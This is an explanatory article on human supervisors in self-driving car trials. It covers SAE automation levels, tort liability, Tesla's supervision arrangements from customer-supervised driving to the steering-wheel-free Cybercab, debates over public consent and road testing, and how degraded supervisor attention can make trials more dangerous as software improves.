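# Human supervisors in self-driving car trials: safety, Tesla's tests, liability, and lessons for AI agents

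## Levels of automation, kinds of supervisor and the basic terms of liability

In a self-driving car trial, a company runs a car on public roads under software control while still finding out how well the software drives. Waymo (owned by Google's parent, Alphabet), Amazon's Zoox and Tesla have all run such trials in the United States. Most trials begin with a human supervisor, a person whose job is to watch the automated system and step in when it goes wrong. The supervisor may sit behind the wheel, in the passenger seat with a stop button, or at a screen in another city. Companies have to decide whether to use a supervisor, and regulators have to decide whether to require one. After a crash, courts may have to decide whether the supervisor, the company or both should pay.

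Tesla offers the fullest example because it has tried most supervision arrangements, from customers who supervise their own cars to taxis with nobody inside. Companies that release AI agents (AI systems that take actions, such as running code or making purchases) now face a similar choice about human supervision, with far less experience.

### Who watches the road, and who acts when the system fails

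Engineers and regulators take much of their vocabulary from *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard from the engineering association SAE International that sorts driving automation into six levels, numbered 0 to 5. The distinctions that matter most here are who watches the road and who must act when the system fails.

On a hypothetical trip, a car carries one passenger three miles across a city, from a hotel to a railway station, on a dry afternoon. It overtakes a cyclist, meets a delivery truck reversing into the road, and reaches a street that a repair crew has closed. Half a mile from the station, heavy rain starts.

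The *driving task* (SAE's full term is "dynamic driving task") is the moment-to-moment work of getting the car along that route, including steering, speeding up and slowing down, noticing and responding to the cyclist and the truck, planning lane changes, and signalling. Choosing the station as the destination is not part of it. The *operational design domain* is the set of conditions for which the maker designed the system. If it covers these city streets only in dry weather, the rain takes the car outside its domain. The *fallback* is the response to leaving the domain or to a failure such as a broken camera. Either a person takes over the driving, or the person or the system brings the car to a *minimal risk condition*, a stable stop that lowers the chance of a crash. The car might pull onto the shoulder, but SAE also allows a stop in the lane of travel, which is not free of risk.

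At Levels 0 to 2 a human watches the road for all three miles. At Level 0 the human does all the driving, perhaps with emergency braking as a backup. A Level 1 system either steers or controls speed, and a Level 2 system does both. The human must still spot the reversing truck if the system misses it and correct the car immediately. Despite its name, Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), the version it sells to car owners, is a Level 2 system, or in plain terms a driver-assistance system.

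At Level 3 the system monitors the road, but a human must stay ready to take over. When rain forces a handover, for example, the system sends an alert and keeps driving for at least several seconds while the person takes back control. SAE compares the alert to a fire alarm, which people can notice without monitoring it. A Level 3 user only has to notice the alert and respond, without the monitoring required of a Level 2 driver.

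At Level 4, no human needs to respond. If a car restricted to dry weather meets rain, the system stops it safely, and a person asleep in the driver's seat counts as a passenger. Level 5 differs only in having no restricted domain, so rain that an ordinary driver could handle would not end the trip. SAE calls systems at Levels 3 to 5 automated driving systems.

Trials are harder to interpret because makers assign these levels and nobody measures them. SAE holds that no complete set of tests could identify a system's level, because the level expresses what the maker intends the finished product to do. A Level 4 prototype therefore stays Level 4 even while a test driver constantly watches the road. That driver may be doing nearly the same job as an attentive person at the wheel of a Level 2 car, but only the Level 4 car's maker plans to remove the human.

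The human's role also depends on the system's design, whatever the human actually does. A Level 2 driver who stops watching the road is still the driver, and a Level 3 user who has dozed off is still the person who is supposed to take over. SAE calls these definitions technical rather than legal, and warns that words like "driver" and "operate" may mean something else in law.

### The possible supervisors

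SAE reserves the word "supervise" for drivers using Level 1 and 2 systems. People use the word more loosely when discussing trials, and here "human supervisor" covers everyone in the table below except the riders in the last row. How much any of them could do for the cyclist depends mostly on what they can see, what controls they have and the delay.

| Supervisor | What the person sees | Controls | How quickly the person can act |
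|---|---|---|---|
| Customer at the wheel | The road, directly | Steering wheel and pedals | At once, if watching |
| Paid safety driver | The road, directly | Steering wheel and pedals | At once, if watching |
| Safety monitor in the passenger seat | The road, directly, but without the driver's mirrors | A button that stops the car | At once for a stop; otherwise only after changing seats |
| Crew of a following car | The car from behind, and the traffic around it | Whatever remote link the company provides | Reaction time plus the delay on the link |
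| Remote assistant | Camera images on a screen, usually after the car's software sends a request | Advice, such as a suggested path | Usually seconds |
| Remote driver | Camera images, a fraction of a second old | Steering, brakes and accelerator, over a network | Under a second once connected, but connecting takes time |
| Nobody | Riders see the road but have no duty to watch it | At most a button that requests a stop | The software alone must act in time |

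The customer and the paid safety driver have identical equipment. California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, the state's testing rules, defines a test driver as someone in the driver's seat who can take over immediately, and Zoox (2025) describes its own paid operators in similar terms. Customers and safety drivers differ in training, working hours and whether they have an employer, and the employer matters a great deal for liability. Expecting either of them to take over immediately is optimistic, because it assumes they are paying attention to the road after what may have been hours without a software mistake.

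The idea of a passenger-seat monitor predates Tesla's robotaxis. In 2021 James Peng, chief executive of the self-driving company Pony.ai, described to Reuters a safety operator in that seat with a red button that could stop the car, according to Claims Journal's *Humans Emerge as Secret Weapon for Autonomous Vehicle Startups* (2021). Tesla's monitors in Austin, Texas, had a "Stop In Lane" button on the touchscreen, and Futurism described one of them using it to avoid a reversing delivery truck. Stopping was the right response there, but it is not always enough. Jalopnik's *Tesla's Austin Robotaxi Rollout Is About Looking Good And Little Else* recounts a ride on which the monitor had to get out in the middle of the road and move to the driver's seat to finish a left turn.

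Electrek's *Awkward Tesla Robotaxi incident proves optics over safety* (2025) argues that moving the supervisor out of the driver's seat reduces safety, which is hard to dispute as far as the controls are concerned. A supervisor outside the driver's seat can stop the car, but one at the wheel can also steer it.

None of SAE's categories fits this monitor well. SAE defines a passenger as someone with no role in operating the car, and an in-vehicle driver as someone who sits at the wheel. The closest case in the standard is a person in the back seat who keeps a self-parking car moving by holding down a button on the key fob, whom SAE calls a remote driver.

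Some trials put the supervisor outside the vehicle, in a following car. Nuro, a self-driving technology company, used one with its R1 delivery vehicle. Phoenix New Times reported that the crew would monitor the R1's driving, look out for police trying to make a traffic stop, and pull the vehicle over in convoy if necessary. The Drive's *The Tesla Robotaxis Roaming Austin Without Safety Monitors* (2026) reported that Tesla had cars follow some of its Austin robotaxis in January 2026. A supervisor following behind may not see a cyclist who cuts across the robotaxi's front, because the robotaxi's body blocks the view.

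Remote assistants and remote drivers are easy to confuse, and companies have strong reasons to insist on the difference. In February 2026 US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies about their remote staff. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, replied for the driverless-truck company Aurora that its remote specialists can only offer information or advice. The truck's software acts on a suggestion only if it can find a safe way to do so, and if nobody answers its request, it makes a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway. Waymo wrote in its letter that its agents do not monitor cars continuously but respond to requests, in "a matter of seconds" on average, while the software keeps driving. Little of that time is network delay, which has a one-way median of about 150 milliseconds from Waymo's American centres and 250 from those abroad. A person presumably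 spends most of it looking at the scene and deciding.

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 agents on duty for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43 cars. The agents could not watch every car constantly even if Waymo wanted them to. They can help with the closed street on the way to the station, but not with the cyclist.

Remote assistants who advise a car but cannot steer it can still contribute to unsafe driving. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office, cites federal crash investigators' finding that a Waymo car passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant. All seven companies whose answers the report covers told the senator that their software would reject dangerous suggestions. One case does not show how often such errors happen, and every company declined to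 disclose how often its remote staff step in.

Remote driving is far more sensitive to delay. The senator's office cites research suggesting that a lag of 300 milliseconds can make it dangerous; at 30 miles per hour, a car covers about 13 feet in that time. Tesla described remote driving as a last resort in its letter. Its staff can take direct control only when the car is moving at 2 miles per hour or less, and can then drive it at no more than 10. They can therefore move a stranded car this way, but not intervene in an emergency at ordinary city speed.

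"Nobody" means that no one in the car is responsible for driving or stopping it. There are usually still remote staff. Riders in Tesla's two-seat robotaxi have a Stop button, which requests an immediate pull-over and connects them to support, according to Tesla's *Cybercab Rider Guide*. The software still has to carry out the stop.

### Who pays: the basic terms

Now suppose the car hits the cyclist, whose medical bills, lost wages and other losses come to $1 million. The terms below are used in American law generally, and the details vary by state.

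*Negligence* is a failure to take the care that a reasonable person would have taken in the same position. The cyclist has to show that somebody owed them a duty of care, fell short of it, and so caused the injury. A safety driver who was watching a video was clearly negligent, but one who was watching the road and had half a second to react probably wasn't. Companies can be negligent in their own right, for instance by hiring an unsuitable driver or scheduling shifts so long that nobody could stay alert.

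*Vicarious liability* makes an employer pay for harm caused by an employee's negligence at work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. If a safety driver on the company's payroll causes a crash by watching a video, the company is liable. A customer at the wheel is not an employee, so the maker is normally not vicariously liable for the customer's negligence. When drivers are hired through a staffing agency, lawyers can dispute who employed them.

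*Product liability* concerns the car and its software. A product has a *design defect* if its design is unreasonably dangerous. The usual way to prove this is to point to a safer design that the maker could feasibly have used, such as one with a camera that checks whether the driver is looking at the road. *Failure to warn* means that the maker did not adequately tell people about a risk it knew of or should have known of, such as the system's tendency to miss cyclists at dusk. A maker can be liable on either ground even if the person in the car was also at fault, because an accident may have more than one legal cause.

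*Comparative fault* is how courts handle that last possibility. A jury gives each party a percentage. Say it assigns 10 percent to the cyclist, who rode without lights, 30 percent to the inattentive person at the wheel, and 60 percent to the company for a defective design. The cyclist's own share comes off the award, which leaves $900,000. If the person at the wheel was an employee, the company owes its own $600,000 and, vicariously, the driver's $300,000. If it was a customer, the company owes $600,000 and the customer, or more likely an insurer, owes the rest. The crash and the percentages are the same, and the company's bill is a third smaller. (Some states let the cyclist collect the whole award from any one defendant, and many give nothing to a claimant who bears most of the fault.)

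*Punitive damages* are added to compensation to punish the wrongdoer and deter others. Carelessness is not enough. The cyclist would typically need to show something like conscious disregard of a serious danger, for example that managers read company logs of near misses with cyclists and continued the trial unchanged.

The supervisor who makes a trial safer may also take the blame when it goes wrong. When a safety driver catches a mistake, it appears in a log as a disengagement, a moment when the human took over or the system handed back control. If the driver misses a mistake and a cyclist is injured, there is a named individual who had a duty to watch. With the seat empty, nobody in the car would have had that duty, and the cyclist's lawyers would turn to the company.

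Blaming the supervisor is sometimes fair, as when someone paid to watch the road watches a video instead. It is harder to judge a supervisor who was trying but had only a stop button when the car needed steering, or who had been watching uneventful traffic for six hours. The company's incentives also depend on who is supervising. When a customer is at the wheel, the customer's share of the damages can reduce what the maker pays, whether or not any ordinary customer could have prevented the crash. An employee's share usually doesn't, because the employer pays that too. But vicarious liability covers only damages, and if prosecutors bring a criminal charge, the employee may face it alone.

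## How Tesla's trials have been supervised since 2025

Tesla has used most of the types of supervisor described above, and since the summer of 2025 it has used several at once in different cities. The table lists its main arrangements in the order they began.

| Arrangement | Who supervises | Position and controls | Permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owners using Full Self-Driving (Supervised), since before 2025 | The customer | Driver's seat; steering wheel and pedals | No special permit |
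| Austin, from June 2025 | A safety monitor, with remote staff in support | Front passenger seat; a stop button | Texas rules, with far fewer barriers than California's |
| San Francisco Bay Area, from July 2025 | A hired driver | Driver's seat; steering wheel and pedals | A California charter-carrier permit |
| Austin without a monitor, from 22 January 2026 | Remote staff; at first, reportedly, the crews of some following cars | Outside the car | Texas rules |
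| Cybercab, from September 2026 | Remote staff | Outside the car, which has no steering wheel or pedals | Texas rules, with a federal query over safety standards |

Tesla and outside observers mostly agree on which supervision arrangements the company has tried, but disagree on how many cars each one covered and what to call it.

### Owners who supervise their own cars

Tesla's customers are by far the largest group of supervisors. Full Self-Driving (Supervised) has 1.7 million paying users worldwide, according to 刘 (2026), *特斯拉股东大会划重点*, a Chinese newspaper's account of the company's annual meeting on 3 December 2026.

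In comments to the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), the state agency that regulates commercial passenger services, Tesla (2025) pointed out that drivers across the United States may use Level 2 systems without a special permit. Tesla also wrote that its cars use visual, audible and vibrating warnings to keep drivers attentive, and that the software switches off for the rest of the drive if the driver still does not seem to be paying attention. The owner's manual warns drivers not to rely on these alerts, because they may have to step in without a warning from the car.

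Owners also have to relearn the system as it changes. Tesla began sending software version 15 to North American customers on 21 November 2026, according to 凤凰网科技's *一文看懂2026特斯拉股东大会* (2026), and an owner who knew where the previous version made mistakes may not know where the new one does. Owners will have to keep supervising for a while yet. Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, has set an internal target of the second quarter of 2027 for a customer version that needs no supervision, according to Potter, in *Tesla Will Sell Cybercabs By The End Of 2026*.

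### Austin with a monitor in the passenger seat

In June 2025 Tesla began carrying passengers in Austin with an employee in the front passenger seat and, normally, nobody behind the wheel. This monitor had a "Stop In Lane" button but had to change seats to drive the car. The arrangement was easy to start in Texas, which has far fewer regulatory barriers than California, according to Reuters' *Musk touts California robotaxis but Tesla does nothing to get permits* (2026).

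Tesla also had staff outside the cars. In a February filing to the CPUC, Tesla (2026) wrote that remote operators in Austin supported the service and that others in the Bay Area gave it "an added layer of redundancy". The operators had to hold US driving licences, work in the United States, complete training, and pass background checks and drug and alcohol tests.

The filing does not specify what these people could do to a moving car. Under the California definition that Tesla (2026) cited in a January filing, "remote operator" covers both people who can drive a car from a distance and people who cannot. Given the speed limits in Tesla's letter to Senator Markey, the remote operators could not have replaced the monitor in an emergency.

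In the February filing, Tesla described its Austin service as autonomous and mentioned only remote staff there, while its remarks about drivers and Level 2 concerned California. Some press coverage misread this. EVXL's *Tesla’s California “Robotaxi” Is a Limo Service, State Regulator Confirms* (2026) reported that Tesla had admitted to relying on in-car human drivers and a Level 2 system in both Austin and the Bay Area, and The News Wheel's *Tesla Is Not Running a Robotaxi Service in California, State Regulator Confirms* repeated the point about drivers. Most Austin cars did still have a human supervisor on board that winter, but a monitor in the passenger seat is not a driver, and the filing is not evidence that the supervisors were there.

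### The Bay Area with hired drivers

The service that Tesla opened in the San Francisco Bay Area in July 2025 looks similar in the app, but a hired driver sits at the wheel and uses Full Self-Driving (Supervised), the same driver-assistance system that owners buy. Tesla runs the service under a charter-party carrier permit, the kind that limousine firms hold. The permit dates from March 2025, according to The News Wheel.

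That permit does not let Tesla carry passengers in autonomous vehicles, even with a safety driver. Just before the launch, CPUC spokesperson Terrie Prosper told ABC7 News that the company had no approval for autonomous passenger service "with or without a driver" and had not applied for any (*Tesla's Bay Area Robotaxi launch*). The service fits the permit because California does not count a Level 2 car as autonomous. State law excludes systems that cannot drive "without the active control or monitoring of a human operator", a passage Tesla quoted in its own favour.

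Pat Tsen, a senior CPUC official, said on a podcast in March 2026 that "Tesla is not operating an autonomous vehicle service." Tsen compared Tesla's service to an Uber driver switching on Full Self-Driving during a trip, EVXL reported. Tesla therefore does not have to send the CPUC the trip locations, mileage and records of stuck vehicles that Waymo and Zoox must provide.

Tesla has nonetheless told the commission that its drivers complete classroom and behind-the-wheel training before they carry passengers, and that it audits their driving afterwards. According to Tesla, they had completed more than 40,000 rides by the end of October 2025, and almost every ride used Full Self-Driving (Supervised) for at least part of the way. The company also argued against any requirement for extra insurance, saying that the driver of a car using the system "retains responsibility for the driving task at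 all times".

It is less clear who employs the supervisors. *Track 1A Decision* (Baker, 2026), a proposed ruling by a CPUC commissioner, explains that the CPUC has let autonomous-vehicle companies use outside contractors as safety drivers through an exemption from its charter rules. Tesla is not in the programme that covers those companies, so it presumably has to follow the ordinary charter rules. Who employs the supervisors could matter after a crash, because vicarious liability depends on it.

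Tesla compared its service with Waymo's after a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025. Waymo's driverless cars stopped in traffic lanes and intersections because they asked remote staff for confirmation faster than the staff could answer. Tesla's cars, which had drivers at the wheel, finished all their rides. Tesla credited its software, which treats a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, but acknowledged that the driver could have taken over at any time. It did not say how often drivers did so. Without that number, the comparison shows that having a person at the wheel helps when remote staff are overloaded, but it is weak evidence of whose software is better.

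### Zero test miles in California

Tesla holds one California permit for autonomous vehicles, issued by the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which allows testing with a human in the driver's seat. Reuters found in the department's records that Tesla logged no miles under the permit in 2025, for the sixth year in a row, and has logged only 562 since 2016. By contrast, holders of testing permits together covered more than 9 million miles between December 2024 and November 2025, according to the California DMV's *Autonomous vehicle permit holders in California* (2026).

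The count is zero because the legal definition of autonomous driving excludes the 40,000 charter rides and every trip California owners took using Tesla's software. If Tesla had tested the same software as an autonomous system, with the same drivers, it would have had to report the miles and the disengagements. The public has no official record of how often Tesla's Bay Area drivers step in.

Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, has often presented California's regulators as the obstacle. In October 2024 he said he would be "shocked" if Tesla did not get approval the following year. In February 2026 a DMV spokesperson told Reuters that the company had not applied for any further permits. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who has advised the DMV, said regulators were ready but Tesla was not.

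In written comments to the DMV, Tesla questioned why companies should have to test on California's roads and meet a minimum mileage there. A company with enough evidence from Texas might reasonably think the extra miles redundant, but that is a reason to change the rule and does not explain why Tesla didn't use a permit it already had. Tesla more likely left it unused because the charter permit gave it paying passengers and driving data without the reporting.

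### Austin without a monitor, and the cities that followed

On 22 January 2026, Musk announced that Austin passengers could ride without a monitor. The same day, Elluswamy wrote that this applied to "a few" of the cars, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tesla Robotaxi Rides Without Safety Monitors Begin in Austin* (2026). A month earlier, Musk had said that Tesla was testing cars with nobody in them.

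That January, Tesla vehicles reportedly followed some of the robotaxis that had an empty front seat. The crew of a following vehicle can notice a robotaxi behaving oddly and perhaps intervene, so rides that Tesla counts as having no monitor may not show how the software does alone.

Tesla then removed the monitors slowly. In March EVXL put the Austin fleet at roughly 42 cars, available to riders less than a fifth of the time, and described the operation as "almost entirely human-supervised". Tesla extended rides without a monitor across the metropolitan area in June. *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* (Bonk, 2026) reported that by 20 August the whole Austin fleet appeared to be running without supervisors on board. If so, the removal took about seven months from the first announcement in January.

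Tesla's expansion to other cities also fell behind schedule. In its shareholder report for the fourth quarter of 2025, Tesla said it would open in Dallas, Houston, Phoenix, Las Vegas, Miami, Orlando and Tampa in the first half of 2026, with preparations in Dallas and Houston further along. Its next quarterly report listed only Dallas and Houston as newly open, according to IT之家's *特斯拉申请内华达州Robotaxi运营许可* (2026). By the second-quarter earnings call, Tesla was reporting unsupervised miles in six cities across two states, according to Fox Business' *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*. At the start of December, the service covered eight cities in Texas and Florida, and Musk still described Las Vegas and Arizona as the next step, according to 刘.

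Tesla obtained a Nevada testing permit in September 2025 and applied in 2026 to run a commercial service with up to 5,000 cars. In August the state's transport regulator approved that number of fully autonomous vehicles for the first 12 months in Clark County, which includes Las Vegas, and approved 1,000 for Waymo. The regulator will issue Tesla's permit only after its staff have checked the company's insurance, vehicle inspections and other conditions, according to Nevada Department of Business & Industry's *Nevada Transportation Authority Approves Autonomous Vehicle Network Applications* (2026). The approved number is a maximum, and Tesla may not have any cars in service under it yet.

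### The Cybercab

Until September 2026 Tesla's robotaxis were ordinary cars, so a monitor could move to the driver's seat and drive if necessary. That is not possible in the Cybercab, a two-seater with no steering wheel or pedals. Tesla began paid Cybercab rides in Austin on 3 September, according to Potter, and later added Dallas, with Miami due on 10 December. Riders can ask the car to stop. Musk told shareholders that Tesla's staff move the car remotely if it gets stuck (Modern Robotics & A.I., *Tesla's 2026 shareholder meeting*, 2026).

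Tesla said at the same meeting that more than 1,000 Cybercabs were in Texas, though fewer may carry passengers on a given day. In March, the Austin fleet had only about 42 cars, and most still carried a supervisor.

After Cybercabs appeared on public streets in Austin, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an inquiry into Tesla's grounds for treating certain federal safety standards as not applicable. American carmakers certify their own vehicles against the federal standards, some of which require equipment that the Cybercab lacks, such as brake pedals and rearview mirrors. NHTSA has proposed new standards for vehicles without human controls, but Potter reported in late October that they had not taken effect.

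In November Tesla started selling the Cybercab to a selected group of customers, according to AFP's *Tesla opens Cybercab sales to 'select customers'* (2026). The price is $29,990, with a $1,000 non-refundable deposit and a compulsory subscription of $299 a month for the self-driving software, according to Klender's *Tesla Cybercab goes on sale for $29,990, slated for December deliveries* (2026). Musk expected to sell "a few" in December and more in 2027. Tesla calls the first deliveries a pilot, meant to show how ownership and fleet management work once the cars leave its direct control.

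Nobody can drive a Cybercab from the inside, so a private owner is in practice a passenger who pays for the car's upkeep and depends on Tesla's software for every trip. Owners of other Teslas supervise the software and are legally the drivers. If a Cybercab stops in the wrong place, its owner also depends on Tesla's remote staff, because the software that would let owners recover a stuck car themselves is not finished.

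### One name for several arrangements

Tesla has called its ride service "Robotaxi" in Austin and the Bay Area. In the CPUC's proceedings, Waymo proposed that companies using Level 2 cars should not be allowed to market their rides as "driverless", "self-driving" or "robotaxi". Tesla replied that state law already forbids misleading advertising and that the commission had no authority over the name. It was willing to tell passengers in advance that the car might use a Level 2 system, and EVXL found that the app's terms say California rides have a safety driver. The proposed decision that Baker published in September covers matters such as airports and purpose-built vehicles but does not cover the name. In China, by contrast, Tesla has renamed Full Self-Driving to a term that means "Tesla Assisted Driving", 刘 reported.

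The name matters because people use it to decide which cars the evidence applies to. A good record in the Bay Area reflects the software plus a trained driver at the steering wheel, so it can't show how the software would do in an empty car. Figures for the "robotaxi fleet" are also hard to interpret unless Tesla says which cars had a supervisor and where that person was.

In March 2026, Tesla's Robotaxi service used the same app and product name in San Francisco and Austin but supervised its cars differently. San Francisco cars had a driver who could brake or swerve, and whom the state regards as the person driving. Most Austin cars had a monitor who could stop the car but not steer it, and a few had no monitor. Cyclists therefore faced different risks in the two cities. If a car hit a cyclist, the cyclist's lawyer would begin with the driver in San Francisco and with the monitor in most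 Austin cases, or with Tesla alone if the car had no monitor.

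## Deciding whether a trial needs a human supervisor

An alert person at the wheel makes a test car safer as long as the software makes mistakes that a person would catch. Most of the disagreement is about whether the person will stay alert. People are worse at watching a machine when it almost never fails, so a trial can become more dangerous as its software improves. People also disagree about what the public has consented to, how much a company learns when the supervisor takes control, and whether having a supervisor tempts companies to test software too early.

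### People who never agreed to take part

A robotaxi passenger has chosen to ride in the car, but a cyclist it overtakes has not chosen to take part in the trial. When Tesla gave an early version of Full Self-Driving to a small group of customers in 2020, it warned them that the software "may do the wrong thing at the worst time". Axios' *We're all guinea pigs for Tesla's latest self-driving tech* (2020) described everyone else on the road as "unwitting subjects" of an experiment. In 2025, *An Open Letter on Robotaxis and Autonomous Vehicles in Washington*, from a union of ride-hail and taxi drivers in Washington State, objected to making the public "unwilling test subjects" and called for human safety operators in the cars.

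Critics sometimes compare road tests with drug trials. Schneier's *AI vs. Human Drivers* quotes a co-author of a book on the subject who thinks regulators would have halted a drug trial that led to as many deaths. Several readers commented that patients die in drug trials all the time, and that regulators look at whether more of them die with the treatment than without it. The readers are right about deaths, but unlike drug trials, road tests put people at risk who haven't agreed to take part, such as cyclists.

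Brad Templeton, a longtime writer on self-driving cars, concedes in Brad Ideas' *Safety Drivers for Robocars* that road tests put the public at risk, but argues that the public already accepts this kind of risk. Teenagers learn to drive on public roads, and restaurants send out drivers with pizzas, without pedestrians' consent. If a test car with a safety driver is no more dangerous than an ordinary car with an ordinary driver, the trial imposes about as much risk as pizza delivery, for a much larger possible benefit.

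This is mostly persuasive, but it treats the risk as one number. Philip Koopman, an engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon University, and William Widen, a law professor at the University of Miami, argue that a good average safety record is not enough, and that a developer must also avoid negligent driving and avoid shifting risk onto vulnerable people. A test fleet might have fewer crashes than human drivers overall and still hit more wheelchair users.

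Having a supervisor doesn't replace the missing consent either. In August 2025 New York City let Waymo test eight cars, with a driver behind the wheel at all times. The Transport Workers Union still opposed the trial in *Waymo testing in NYC is a danger to the traveling public*, and the city declined to renew the permits when they expired at the end of March 2026, according to the union's newsletter.

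Nobody can ask every pedestrian to agree to a trial, so agreement has to come through public bodies. Consumer Reports (2026) wrote to a US Senate committee that in its December 2024 survey, 52 percent of American adults wanted local government to keep the power to decide whether and how autonomous vehicles may use local roads, while 21 percent did not. The consent argument therefore supports public permission and a low level of risk, and it supports having a supervisor only as a way to keep the risk low.

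### Mistakes that nobody thought to test for

A company could avoid this problem by testing only in simulators and on private tracks, if it knew what to test. *Ethics, Safety, and Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman, Kuipers and colleagues, 2021) discusses a finding by Koopman's team that a widely used computer-vision system failed to detect people in yellow raincoats and high-visibility vests. The system could miss them through long stretches of video in which any human would have seen them at once. An engineer who had never suspected this failure would have had no reason to test for it in a simulator.

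Templeton's 2018 essay describes other limits, though simulators have presumably improved since then. Cameras, radar and laser sensors are hard to simulate faithfully. A company can also run its software on sensor recordings from a car driven by a human, but if the software would have turned left where the human went straight, the recording can't show what would have happened next. In *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020), Waymo treats simulation, closed courses and public roads as all necessary, and says road testing provides some of the most direct measures of how well its cars perform.

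All this is a reason to test on the road, but a road test needs a supervisor only because the developer expects to find mistakes. Koopman made that point in *The Lesson Learned from the Tempe Arizona Autonomous Driving System Testing Fatality*, about the 2018 crash in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian. The test was meant to find defects, Koopman wrote, and "That's why there is a human safety driver." On this view, blaming the technology for having defects misses the point, because the company had put a person in the car to deal with them.

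People are useful as a backup partly because they make different mistakes from software. The vision system may miss a road worker in a lime-green vest, who is probably the easiest person on the street for a safety driver to see. Templeton thinks the errors of car and driver should be mostly independent, and that drivers may pay more attention in complicated traffic, where the software is also more likely to have trouble.

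Suppose the software does miss the road worker, and the safety driver brakes. Nobody is hurt, and the company logs a disengagement. Its engineers can rebuild the scene in a simulator, estimate whether the car would have hit the worker if the driver hadn't braked, and correct the fault in every car in the fleet. Without a safety driver, they might have learned of the fault from a collision.

The disengagement log can mislead, though, because it includes unnecessary takeovers and may leave out mistakes that the supervisor didn't notice and that happened to cause no harm. The number of disengagements can fall because the software is improving or because the supervisor has stopped paying attention.

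### Why Waymo stopped relying on people to take over

Waymo's best-known evidence against human backup comes from an informal trial at Google, before Waymo was a separate company. In autumn 2012 the team had a car that could drive itself safely on highways and thought its work was finished. It lent some of the cars for commuting to other employees, who promised to keep watching the road. "The cars performed flawlessly. The people did not," Google's Astro Teller later said, according to Afflictor's *The Cars Performed Flawlessly. The People Did Not*.

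Some of the employees put on makeup or played with their phones at highway speed, according to The Drive's *Google axed Autopilot feature after catching drivers sleeping behind the wheel*. DSHR's Blog (2026) cites two former Google engineers whose cameras had shown people climbing into the back seat and out of an open window while the car was moving. Business Insider reported that one employee fell asleep at about 55 miles per hour. This ended the trial after a few weeks, according to Jalopnik's *Google's Waymo Asked People To Test Its Semi-Autonomous Car Tech*.

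Teller concluded that "humans cannot be a backup system for the computer". John Krafcik, then Waymo's chief executive, said that the better the driver-assistance system was, "the more likely humans would be to trust it too much". In 2013 the team gave up on driver assistance and set out to build a car in which everybody would be a passenger.

The story deserves some caution because Google published no figures from the trial, the participants were commuters rather than people whose job was to watch the road, and Waymo's executives told the story while promoting driverless cars as the alternative.

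Waymo still used supervisors in its own tests. By late 2020 its cars had driven more than 20 million miles on public roads, most of them with a trained operator in the driver's seat. It rejected a finished product that customers would have to supervise. The Google trial is therefore strongest as evidence against arrangements like Tesla's, in which owners supervise their own cars. It is also some evidence against relying on paid supervisors, who face the same boredom. The safety driver in the Uber crash was a paid supervisor.

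### When better software makes a trial more dangerous

Simple arithmetic can show how attention and software quality combine. Koopman and Osyk (2019), in *Safety Argument Considerations for Public Road Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, argue that a safety case for road testing has to account both for how often the software fails and for how well supervisors cope with failures at that rate. Three quantities are enough for a rough version:

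- *e* is the number of dangerous errors the software makes per mile, meaning errors that end in a crash unless somebody steps in.
- *m* is the share of those errors that the supervisor misses or reacts to too late.
- *i* is the number of crashes per mile that the supervisor's own interventions cause.

Without a supervisor, the car crashes *e* times per mile. With one, it crashes *e* × *m* + *i* times per mile.

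This example assumes for now that *i* is zero. An early version of the software makes one dangerous error every 10,000 miles. The supervisor, who has learned to expect trouble, misses 1 percent of the errors, so the car crashes once every million miles. Engineers then reduce the error rate tenfold, to one every 100,000 miles. The supervisor has now gone weeks without seeing an error and misses 20 percent of them, so the car crashes once every 500,000 miles, twice as often as before.

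These numbers are illustrative and don't come from a trial. They also don't mean that the improved software is better off without a supervisor, as the table shows. The table's last row adds a hypothetical mature version with a supervisor who misses half of the errors.

| Software | Crashes without a supervisor (*e*) | Share missed (*m*) | Crashes with a supervisor, if *i* is zero | Supervisor does net harm if interventions cause more than |
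|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 1 per 10,000 miles | 1% | 1 per 1 million miles | about 1 crash per 10,100 miles |
| Improved | 1 per 100,000 miles | 20% | 1 per 500,000 miles | 1 crash per 125,000 miles |
| Mature | 1 per 10 million miles | 50% | 1 per 20 million miles | 1 crash per 20 million miles |

For any given version of the software, the supervisor helps when interventions cause fewer crashes than they prevent, which means *i* is less than *e* × (1 − *m*). Removing the distracted supervisor from the improved car would make it crash five times as often. By Templeton's rough figures, human drivers have a police-reported accident about once in 500,000 miles. If the crashes are of similar severity, the improved car is about as dangerous as an ordinary car when supervised and much more dangerous when unsupervised.

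The company should improve its supervision as the software's error rate falls. If the software makes a tenth as many errors, but the supervisor goes from missing 1 percent of them to missing more than 10 percent, the trial becomes more dangerous than it was.

Companies may be inclined to relax supervision as their software matures, which Koopman calls "intuitive – but dangerously incorrect" on the blog Safe Autonomy (2019). Koopman describes a "valley of degraded supervision", in which the software fails too rarely to hold the supervisor's attention but still too often to be safe. Relaxing supervision remains a mistake until the software is nearly as safe as a human driver. Templeton suspected a similar "valley of danger" and placed cruise control on its safe side, because drivers have to adjust it every few miles, which keeps them aware of its limits. Koopman illustrates the valley with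 hypothetical curves, which show that it is plausible but not how deep it is or when a particular company is in it. A company could find out by testing how often its own supervisors miss errors, on the road or in a driving simulator.

Interventions can also cause crashes. A supervisor may swerve away from a cyclist whom the software was already avoiding and hit somebody else, or brake hard for a shadow and be struck from behind. These crashes add little to the early software's crash rate, but suppose they happen once every 5 million miles in the mature car. That car would then crash once every 4 million miles with the supervisor and once every 10 million without, so the supervisor would make its crash rate two and a half times as high.

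Better software presumably leads to fewer interventions, and *i* should fall too. But some unnecessary interventions would remain even with perfect software. They are a good reason to remove the supervisor eventually, but not to start a trial without one. A company needs evidence that errors are extremely rare to know that it is in the last row of the table, and collecting that evidence takes a very large number of miles.

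### Whether a supervisor excuses weaker software

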